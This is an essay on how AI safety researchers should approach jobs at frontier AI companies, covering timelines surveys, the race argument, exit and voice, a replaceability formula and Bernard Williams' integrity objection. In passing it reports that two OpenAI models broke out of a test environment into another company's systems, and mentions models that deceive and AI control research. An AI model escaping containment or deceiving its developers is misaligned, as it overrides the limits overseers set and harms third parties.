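# How AI safety researchers should work with colleagues who are building powerful AI and expect it soon

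## The two groups and the problem between them

A safety researcher's main aim at work is to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whoever the employer is, while a capabilities researcher's is to make AI systems more powerful. Many researchers in both groups work at frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Older writing calls these firms "labs".

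Many safety researchers most fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and may be too capable for anyone to stop. When these researchers take jobs at frontier companies, they join the people building the technology they fear. If their new colleagues expect to finish it within a few years, the researchers have to decide quickly what to work on, what to say and whether to stay.

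### Where the line blurs

Job titles and company language are poor guides to who belongs in which group. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. "Safe" and related words appeared 13 times in 2016 and 687 times in 2024, while "ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year. A word used this often covers topics from child protection to human extinction, and many people with "safety" in their job description never work on extinction risk.

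The work is also hard to separate into safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less dangerous to use and easier to sell. A capability side effect is the speed-up in AI capabilities that a piece of safety work causes (many authors write "capabilities externality").

Some people also move between the groups. Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the stage when a model acquires its basic abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he also co-wrote OpenAI research on how neural networks reason internally, a standard safety topic, and moved into safety research at Anthropic a week before he resigned in September 2026. He had worked on capabilities for nearly all of his career, but by the time he left he shared safety researchers' fears.

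People who build stronger models because they believe a careful company has to lead are harder to classify. They ultimately hope for safety, but they spend their days on capabilities work, so they are capabilities researchers by the definitions above. Their reasons matter a great deal for whether they are right to do that work.

### How they came to share employers

People worried about the dangers of AI before today's leading AI companies existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and many prominent researchers credit his writings with bringing them into the field, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. Most academics regarded the subject as fringe until quite recently, but some of the people who took it seriously started AI companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that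 AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped found OpenAI that December.

These were attractive places for safety researchers of that period to work, with more resources, more protected research time and more prestige than a university. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the main reason was distrust of how OpenAI's leaders handled safety, though some also mentioned personal conflict. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, commits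 it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Cost then also drew the research to the companies. By 2025 a frontier model needed more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, which no university department could pay for. Researchers who wanted to study the strongest models went to the companies that owned them, although Transformer found that some employees get little better access than academics. From around 2022 the companies also tightened control over what staff could publish.

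Anthropic had roughly 940 employees when 2024 ended and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least four in five of its staff therefore arrived in those 21 months, and a safety researcher joining today can't assume that colleagues came for the founders' reasons. Anthropic has also lost the trust of some old allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

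The two groups are still close. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has a founder and several researchers who used to work at frontier companies. Safety researchers around San Francisco commonly have friends, former coworkers and partners at these companies. Information spreads quickly through these ties, but they also make it harder to quarrel in public, because the other person may be a flatmate.

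### What "short timelines" means in numbers

People with short timelines believe that AI able to do most human intellectual work, or to automate AI research, will arrive within a few years. This is close to the ordinary view at Anthropic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of those staff think AI could by then handle at least four-fifths of their current work, while only 5% of US workers expect that of their own jobs.

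The median respondent to a survey at Anthropic thinks that by the end of 2030 AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report on the survey. Of the survey's answers, this one is the most directly relevant to the definition.

Anthropic staff and the American public largely agree about what AI can do now and disagree mostly about how fast it will improve. Roughly a quarter of each group thinks current AI can design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten staff expect AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of Americans.

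The 91% comes from a poll Anthropic ran of its own staff in August 2026. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports 1,334 replies, about a quarter of the workforce reported in September. The respondents are worth listening to because they see unreleased models, but they may be biased, because they chose to work at Anthropic and many own shares whose price depends on AI improving quickly. The public may be moving towards their view, as a second survey in September put the US figure at 44%.

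A panel without that stake gives later dates for a harder test. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members estimated how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and in what year they would agree if that happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave 80%, and the year 2047.

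The two surveys conflict less than their dates suggest. An AI could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize years before it could beat good accountants, lawyers and editors at nearly everything they do. The panel's answers also vary widely. Assuming the milestone comes this century, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Someone who held both median views would put the overall chance at about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A 20% chance within 13 years doesn't amount to short timelines, but it is still cause for concern.

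There is recent evidence on both sides. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human about 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such tests use tidy tasks that a machine can mark. Naam argues that figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show shorter tasks and slower growth than the well-known forecasts of imminent superintelligence assume. The Mythos result doesn't answer that objection, since it comes from the kind of test Naam distrusts.

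### What a colleague's short timelines change

A safety researcher may work beside someone who expects AI research to be mostly automated by 2030. If the colleague is right, research outside the AI companies has little time to be useful. A six-year doctorate begun in autumn 2026 would not end until 2032, whereas the forecasting panel's median date would leave time for nearly four in a row. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, told Transformer that someone who expects a takeoff within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. This pushes safety researchers towards the companies, where a finding can reach the next model without waiting for a journal.

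Mistakes also become harder to undo. When a new model arrives every few years, developers can study the failures of the last one before building the next. If AI systems do most of the development, several generations could pass before anyone understands what went wrong with the first. On a smaller scale, a researcher who loses credibility by picking the wrong fight in 2027 may not have a decade to earn it back.

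Acting on short timelines can do harm if they are wrong. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的"抽象"B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, says that before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Dario Amodei's safety team there worried that the model might reach human-level general intelligence, and that this worry delayed a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft by months. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and was nowhere near that level. That doesn't mean current warnings are wrong, but a researcher who gives up a doctorate or a friendship because of a predicted date should remember that good people have made such predictions and been wrong.

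Short timelines also strengthen the race argument, the claim that building very powerful AI first is justified, despite the danger, because somebody will build it soon whatever we do, and if we hold back, it will be somebody less careful. The journalist Jasmine Sun attributes this reasoning to Amodei in a passage quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*. TVN24's *Głęboko wierzymy, że AI może zabić wszystkich ludzi* reported that Coxon, who rejects the argument, summarised Anthropic's position in nearly the same terms.

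The same argument can be made on commercial grounds. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself, and that it will not adopt pacing alone. Pacing is deliberately slowing AI development, usually by agreement among companies or states. By this reasoning, a firm would keep developing AI whether safety or revenue motivated it, so a colleague cannot infer its motive from the fact that it continues.

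If powerful AI is 25 years off, a company can stop for two years and still matter, and governments have time to negotiate a treaty, but if it is three years off, a two-year stop would put the company out of the race. This is why the race argument is so persuasive to people inside these firms who believe in short timelines. But short timelines also weaken the argument, because being first helps only if the leader knows how to make the system safe or can use the lead to find out, and three years leaves little time to learn how.

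Critics also dispute the first premise. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, also quoted in The Week, replies that no vision of the future is inevitable, however much money backs it. But each company that accepts the premise makes it truer for the others. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls the situation a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone.

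Game theorists distinguish two versions of this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would keep racing even if certain that the others had stopped, whereas in an assurance game, each would gladly stop if given proof that the others had. Good verification therefore solves an assurance game but not a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for tools to slow development jointly. They were treating the problem as closer to an assurance game. It is harder to know whether their employers would stop, because no one has yet offered them proof that their competitors had.

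Colleagues with short timelines already believe that AI might transform the world within the decade, and they are building it anyway. A safety researcher therefore can't win them over by explaining the stakes.

### Colleagues who are afraid and colleagues who are not

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, but he stayed in his job. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to TVN24, he also wrote that he thinks the risk from current models is small and that he worries instead about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that he fears nobody is prepared for rapid growth in machine intelligence, and has called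 for a coordinated slowdown and for governments to step in. Amodei has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, while his company trains stronger models.

Other colleagues expect powerful AI just as soon but don't feel the same dread. They may think that misalignment is an ordinary engineering fault which developers will fix as they meet it, or that the benefits are so large that delay would do more harm. The survey figures above don't directly measure how many people hold these views. Optimism is common among experts, though. Of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 57.5% expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a similar gap in an interview with Robert Wiblin. But the median date given by the institute's experts is 2050, so many of the optimists among them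 evidently don't expect the change soon.

A safety researcher needs a different conversation with each group. Hubinger and a critic who wants Anthropic to stop largely agree about the danger. They disagree about whether a careful company at the front lowers the risk, and what evidence would show that it doesn't. A colleague who isn't afraid disagrees about the danger itself, and experiments on how models misbehave might change their mind. Those experiments wouldn't be news to Hubinger, whose job is to produce them.

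Some people don't fit in just one group. In July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that humanity is now "in the singularity", the point at which technology outruns human intelligence and control. Days later, he said on another podcast that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to adapt (ARY News, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare*, 2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and he said the incident had affected him viscerally.

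### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard economist's account of what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, goes wrong. It distinguishes exit, which is leaving, from voice, which is any attempt to change the organisation from within or by protest. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives them time to try to change the organisation. Voice is also more effective when people can leave, because managers listen more closely to someone who might.

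Hirschman began with a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though customers could switch to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched first. The state covered the lost revenue, so their leaving did the railway little harm, and it no longer had to deal with their complaints. A rich frontier AI company could end up in the same condition if its most worried researchers resign one by one.

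He also saw that exit works poorly against what he called public evils, which are harms that reach people whether or not they belong to the organisation. A customer who stops using a bad railway escapes its problems, but a researcher who leaves a frontier company out of fear of human extinction is just as exposed to that risk as before and has less influence over it. Hirschman noticed that the worse the organisation becomes, the stronger the case seems for staying to prevent something worse still, and that a person can keep reasoning this way for years.

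A safety researcher faces these choices in roughly the order of a career. The first is whether to take a job at a frontier company. A closely related question is whether such work is permissible even when it does good, so the race argument has to hold up morally as well as strategically. Researchers who join must choose projects, decide what to publish, and get on with capabilities colleagues from day to day. Later come the harder decisions about whether to criticise colleagues or the employer in public while still employed there, and whether to report danger to people outside the company. Researchers then have to decide whether to leave and what to say when they do. People who never joined, or who have already left, have to decide how to treat those who stay.

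## Deciding whether to take a job at a frontier company

A safety researcher with an offer from a frontier company has to compare how likely a catastrophe is if they take the job and if they don't. If taking the job makes a catastrophe less likely, they have a reason to accept. This is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened if the researcher had chosen differently. Whether it is right to help a dangerous enterprise, even when the help does good, is a separate moral question.

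Many people start with 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do a lot of good, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". Its staff think that a frontier company is the best place for some of their readers, and that some jobs there may be extremely harmful. The organisation discloses a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Even so, 80,000 Hours tells readers to avoid most jobs at these companies unless they trust the leadership a great deal.

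80,000 Hours' advice has become more cautious. The original version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said that many roles had high potential to reduce risk, and it listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as one attraction. The current version dates mostly from August 2024, after several senior safety researchers quit OpenAI that spring. It says "some roles" instead of "many roles", and that influence over a company's decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

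### Research that needs a frontier company

A researcher at one of these companies has computing power that no university can match, and can study a model before its release and ask questions of the people who trained it. Some work depends on this access, such as testing whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon, or developing ways to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors.

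Nathan Labenz gives a further reason in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of his AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Bad behaviour such as deception can appear quite suddenly between one generation of models and the next, so a researcher who has only the best open model may be studying an outdated problem. He doesn't think this applies to all safety work, because researchers still understand so little about what happens inside neural networks that they can learn plenty from models anyone can download. His guest, Ben Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, wants anyone who joins a frontier company to have a concrete plan that they couldn't carry out elsewhere.

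Safety findings also reach deployed systems more directly when the researcher works inside the company. An outsider's discovery changes a model only if someone at the company reads about it, thinks it worth adapting and finds the time. An insider has a manager whose job includes arguing for the work to be adopted. Todd gives this a lot of weight, because a safety idea does little good until someone has worked out the details of building it into the product.

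Outsiders have still had a good deal of success. Todd's example is Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped pioneer AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its developers. The companies took up the idea later. A junior employee usually joins a research programme that somebody else chose. That is fine if the programme is good, but someone with an unusual idea may find it easier to pursue at a non-profit or during a doctorate. Companies can also restrict how their employees work with outsiders, as well as what they publish.

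Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 with a specific plan, which was to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He is a philosopher who had spent almost seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he considers the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He partly agrees, but he thinks an obedient system could also cause a disaster if its instructions were badly written, as King Midas's wish was. He also thinks the document's contents may affect how well developers can train a model to follow it. He could hardly do this work outside Anthropic, and he thought himself unusually well suited to it.

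Carlsmith also wanted to see firsthand how a company makes the decisions he had been writing about. This knowledge is valuable, but employees often can't share it. Before he joined Anthropic, he and the company agreed that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there, and could otherwise write freely as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. A new graduate might not get those terms, but can ask what the rules are before signing.

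### How much a newcomer can change

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky says a competitive company can do things for safety that a non-profit can't. It can make a safety measure cheap enough for rivals to copy, and it can tell the world what the strongest models are doing. It can also attract staff by behaving responsibly, so rivals have to behave better to compete for the same people.

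Some evidence suggests that AI companies copy each other's safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's example influenced them. But a company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. Carlsmith makes this point about Anthropic's revisions, and he distrusts any plan that relies on the company accepting crippling commercial losses for safety.

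A whole company does these things, and one new employee contributes a small part. Changing the company's direction is much harder. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was working on how to control AI more capable than people. The team reportedly never got it. Several of its senior members, who had far more standing than a new recruit would, left in spring 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

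Staff have more power when they act together, though they don't always use it for safety. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, and employees forced his return by threatening to leave.

Events in 2026 were more encouraging. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that after Coxon resigned in September, some AI workers urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Altman told OpenAI's employees that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals, and within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described a revolt by elite researchers that was reshaping both companies. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks objections from staff have achieved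 a remarkable amount for the effort involved, partly because companies are afraid of losing talent.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to people who stayed. The executives spoke after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July, and a resignation set off September's arguments. Curi's rebels are also elite researchers, whom a company would struggle to replace. Critics who advise everyone to turn these jobs down argue that nobody entering the field now will be able to slow a company from within. They are probably right about one person acting alone, but someone who joins in 2027 could be one of the people a revolt needs.

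### Skills, money and motives

Working at a frontier company also builds career capital, meaning skills, contacts and a reputation that make later work more effective. 80,000 Hours rates these jobs among the best for building it. Critics reply that the companies are now so selective that anyone they hire can already do good research elsewhere. The reputation can also count against people. Governments and independent testers may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they have to judge.

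Career capital is worth less to people with short timelines. On the podcast, Todd calculates that if you spend a year making yourself 20% more productive, you need about five years of work to make up for the lost year. He counts the time until a person's best opportunities to help, which may come after very powerful AI arrives, and suggests planning over five to ten years. By his arithmetic, a researcher who thinks everything will be settled in three years shouldn't take a job mainly for what it teaches.

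Pay and prestige also influence the decision, though people tend to leave them out when they explain it. Todd observes that it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful thing you could do is work for a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, similarly says that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. This doesn't mean a well-paid job can't be the best one. But a researcher who wants the job should look harder for reasons against it, preferably with a friend who has nothing to gain, before having colleagues and shares at the company makes that more difficult.

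### When safety work helps the company

The standard example of safety work that also makes models more capable is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people rate highly. Researchers developed it to make models behave as intended, but it also turned them into products that millions of people wanted. Critics expect much of the current safety work to have the same effect. Engineers can use research on how a network works to make it more efficient, and a test for a dangerous ability gives developers a score to improve.

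80,000 Hours accepts the point about human feedback but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall. Todd thinks progress would be very fast even without safety research, and that going without it would be frightening. The critics would answer that a company uses any finding for whatever most of its staff are trying to do, and staffing and spending figures support this. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and that spending on them looks negligible compared with spending on more powerful systems.

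Since 2024 some opponents of building ever larger models have argued that a good safety team does harm even if none of its findings speeds up AI. Engineers make an aircraft or a medical device safe by designing and testing it for a narrow set of uses. But a frontier company sells one model for almost every use, and replaces it with a stronger one before anyone has worked out all the ways it can fail. The critics conclude that a safety team can do very little to make the model safe, though it can do a lot to make it seem safe. The company needs investors, customers and regulators to keep tolerating it, and a respected safety team reassures them. People who feel reassured don't demand restrictions, which the critics think are the only thing that would work.

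The argument depends on safety research being nearly hopeless, which most people who do it don't believe. Many of them hope for methods that work long enough for AI systems to do much of the remaining safety research, rather than a method that could control an AI of any strength. This may fail, and Carlsmith, who has written up a version of the plan, calls it nowhere near good enough. But if the plan has a real chance of success, even a poor one, the safety that a team adds could outweigh the reassurance it gives.

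The argument about perception also supports a boycott better than it supports one person's refusal. A regulator can see that a company has a safety team, but can't easily tell whether its newest member was the best applicant or the fourth best. One researcher who joins therefore adds almost nothing to the company's reputation, but may still improve safety. If every good researcher refused, outsiders would probably notice.

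Companies can also alarm people by what they publish about their models. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI's account of the July escape led employees at three companies to meet to discuss what to do, and many of them agreed that the industry was building AI too fast.

On the other side, Wiblin says Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill, though it presents itself as the company that wants regulation. The bill would have let the federal government stop a training run only by proving an imminent risk to a single court in Washington, and each order would have expired after 45 days. If lawmakers listened to Anthropic because they trusted it on safety, its safety researchers had helped earn that trust.

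### Replaceability, with invented numbers

If a researcher declines the job, someone else might do most of the same work. Taking this into account can reverse a decision based only on what the researcher would do in the job.

Suppose a company offers a safety post to a candidate and has a runner-up in mind. Let s be the candidate's safety output and a the acceleration in AI progress that their work causes. Let s′ and a′ be the same quantities for the runner-up, and p the chance that the company fills the post anyway. The safety lost per unit of acceleration is k, and o is the value of the best work the candidate could do elsewhere. Then:

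Net effect = (s − p·s′) − k·(a − p·a′) − o

The first bracket is the safety work that happens only because the candidate joins, and the second is how much their joining speeds up AI development.

As an invented example, let s = 10, s′ = 8, a = a′ = 1, k = 2 and o = 3. If the company is 90% likely to fill the post anyway (p = 0.9), the candidate adds 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 units of safety work. The extra acceleration subtracts 0.2 and the outside work they gave up was worth 3, so the net effect is −0.4. Even an excellent researcher makes things slightly worse here by taking the job, because the likely replacement is nearly as good. If p is 0.5, the same person adds 6, loses 1 and gives up 3, for a net effect of +2. Taking the job and staying outside are equally good when p is about 0.83.

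The value of p depends on how the company hires. If it has money for only four researchers, a candidate who declines makes room for the fifth on the list, and p is close to 1. If it hires everyone who is good enough, a candidate who accepts adds to the team, and p is close to 0. Safety teams are said to have many more applicants than places, which suggests a high p, but 80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that the companies are short of talent. A candidate can ask the hiring manager what will happen to the post if they say no.

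The value of an outside job also depends on who would fill it otherwise. On the podcast, Labenz said that METR was desperate for people. A researcher who goes there may do work that would otherwise not get done, while one who joins a safety team with plenty of applicants may add only the difference between their work and the runner-up's.

The formula also leaves out what the runner-up does instead. Suppose they go to a non-profit and do work worth 2. That is a change only if the company would otherwise have hired them, so at p = 0.9 it adds 1.8, and the total rises from −0.4 to +1.4. If they instead take a job where they do 2 units of harm, the total falls to −2.2. Either change is larger than the original total. The runner-up may also take a job from a third person, who then takes one from a fourth. This is one reason 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is too hard to model to count for much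 in a decision. The formula is still useful because two people who disagree about a job can use it to find which number they disagree about.

It also treats the candidate as the only person deciding. If everyone worried about AI declined, the companies would have no worried runners-up to hire. Karnofsky considered this in an 80,000 Hours interview and thought progress would slow only slightly, because too many of the people building AI don't want to slow down. He would like slower progress but thought a mass withdrawal would be bad on balance. He said he would be very surprised if Elon Musk secretly wished to slow down. Fourteen months later, Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call for slower development. Agreeing is easy before anyone has asked you to stop, but Karnofsky's view of who wants to race is less convincing now than it was in 2025.

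### What short timelines do to the sum

Short timelines mean that a researcher gives up less by joining a frontier company if the alternative is writing papers and hoping that somebody at OpenAI reads them in time. A researcher who would otherwise work on policy may give up more, because the next few years could be the only chance to prepare an international pause.

A given amount of acceleration probably also does more harm than it used to. Karnofsky argues that a delay ten years ago would have achieved little because few people were ready to use the time. Now there is plenty of safety work to do, and acceleration leaves less time for it, so k is higher.

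80,000 Hours gives two reasons why k might be lower than it looks, or even negative. First, the world's stock of computer chips keeps growing even when research on models slows, so a pause in that research could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities once developers had new methods and a large supply of hardware to run them on. Second, it could help if an unusually responsible company stayed ahead of careless ones. Both arguments serve the companies' interests, and the second applies only if the company really is unusually responsible.

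With the invented numbers for the safety post, the results change like this:

| Situation | k | o | Net effect at p = 0.9 | Net effect at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 3 | −0.4 | +2 |
| Short timelines; the outside work is research that may arrive too late | 6 | 1 | +1.2 | +2 |
| Short timelines; the outside work is urgent policy work | 6 | 5 | −2.8 | −2 |

Two researchers with the same timelines can both reason well and still reach opposite conclusions about joining a frontier company. Todd thinks much of the disagreement comes from how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone who believes alignment research has almost no chance of succeeding will see an indefinite pause as the only hope. Someone who expects humanity to get through, and wants to improve the odds, will be keener on joining. Todd is uncertain enough to want people working on both approaches.

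Short timelines also affect the supply of candidates. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026), the head of the job board wrote that the year's AI progress had made work on AI far more valuable relative to other causes. The board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. If this leads experienced people to move into AI safety, more of them will compete for the same posts, and p will rise unless the companies add enough posts to match.

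### Safety posts and capabilities posts

Replaceability has the opposite effect for a capabilities job. Suppose neither the candidate nor the runner-up would produce any safety work, so s and s′ are both zero. Let a = 5 and a′ = 4, with k = 2 and o = 3 as at the start. The net effect of joining is −9 at p = 0.5 and −5.8 at p = 0.9. A likely replacement makes joining look less bad, which is why people who want a capabilities job so often say that somebody else would do it anyway.

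Even if someone else would certainly fill the job (p = 1), the result of taking it is still −5. The outside work the candidate gave up accounts for 3 of that, and being better than the runner-up at making AI more powerful accounts for the other 2. 80,000 Hours makes the same point without the algebra. A company that offers you a job has judged that you'll do it better than the next person, and if the work is harmful, doing it better means doing more harm.

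Some people defend a capabilities job as training for later safety work. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours estimated that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. On that estimate, one more capabilities researcher would add a six-thousandth to the total, and might learn enough to lead an important area of safety later. The fraction is misleadingly small, because most of those authors worked far from the frontier, and one good engineer on the team that trains a company's next model does a much larger share of the work that advances it. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in the argument but is wary of it, since people can use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything.

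Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that transforms the world. This excludes most jobs at a frontier company, including those in sales, fundraising and communications. It favours jobs in safety research, in policies for releasing models safely, and in information security, which includes preventing model theft. Security work probably helps even at a badly run company, because a stolen model is dangerous whoever built it.

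A candidate can't always tell from a job title whether the work will reduce risk or speed up AI progress. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours suggested that work done after pretraining was less likely to speed up progress than building larger models. The next month, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, whose improvements came largely from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so that distinction is now of little use. The job can also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies inviting applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles. Candidates should ask who can reassign them and decide beforehand what work they would refuse.

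### Choosing between companies

Carlsmith thinks an employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the company is already doing. If the company does more harm than good, a new employee will probably add to the harm unless their own work does enough to counteract it. He believes that Anthropic is good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Today's industry looks worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he acknowledges that this comparison ignores what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

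After he resigned, Coxon compared his two former employers in posts quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but kept building because of the race argument. This is one man's impression, and he had just left both companies. If he is right, a safety researcher would find more people who share their fears at Anthropic, but not necessarily a company more willing to stop.

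Recruiters and future colleagues are poor guides to a company's character, because most of them joined after deciding they approved of it. 80,000 Hours recommends looking at what the company has spent money on and which deals it has signed. Todd would ask whether it kept its commitments when doing so was expensive. OpenAI did badly by that standard with the computing power it promised its superalignment team. In July 2024, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* called for 80,000 Hours to stop advertising any OpenAI jobs, and described the case against Anthropic as less clear. The board kept listing OpenAI jobs, but only those in security and direct safety work.

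The differences between companies may also shrink. The companies all need to sell stronger models quickly, and 80,000 Hours expects this to make them behave more alike. When Wiblin reviewed a few weeks of news in late 2026, he found serious scandals at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Choosing the most careful company has a drawback, because so many other safety researchers make the same choice. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the field's talent, which encourages groupthink and leaves other places short of people. He admits that he made the problem worse by joining.

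A small group of worried employees might achieve more at a careless company, because nobody there has yet taken the easy precautions. People in the field call this idea "ten people on the inside". Todd, who discussed it with Labenz, thinks it worth considering for a very unusual kind of person, and would like every leading company to have some safety-minded staff. But he has noticed that people who disagree with their employer's mission tend to quit within a couple of years, as nearly all of the most safety-minded people at OpenAI have done. A candidate considering this plan should judge it by what they could achieve in two years, some of which they will spend learning how the company works.

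## Whether the work is permissible even when it does good

Joining a frontier company could be wrong even if a researcher has considered replaceability and concluded that joining would make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others, even though more people would live. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, find it hard to explain why, and most philosophers aren't consequentialists. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* cites a survey of 931 professional philosophers in which only 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

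### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams published two short cases that people still use to argue about jobs like these. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* abridges both.

In the first, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain of his wife's job is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

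A utilitarian, the kind of consequentialist who counts only well-being, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, in a way that we aren't for what other people do. Pomona College's lecture notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) call the doctrine he was attacking "negative responsibility". If George refuses and the rival makes a deadlier gas, that is the rival's doing. But George would have to spend his working life on something he deeply opposes if he took the job. Williams thought he would then lose his integrity, by which he meant the unity between a person's deepest commitments and their actions.

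People who refuse such jobs often hear that they only want to keep their hands clean. Williams called this charge an appeal to squeamishness. He thought that people who make it are only asking the refuser to look at his own feelings as a utilitarian would, and are adding no new argument. But he also thought that a utilitarian should ignore guilt about an act that does the most good. So George can't persuade a utilitarian by pointing out how bad he would feel.

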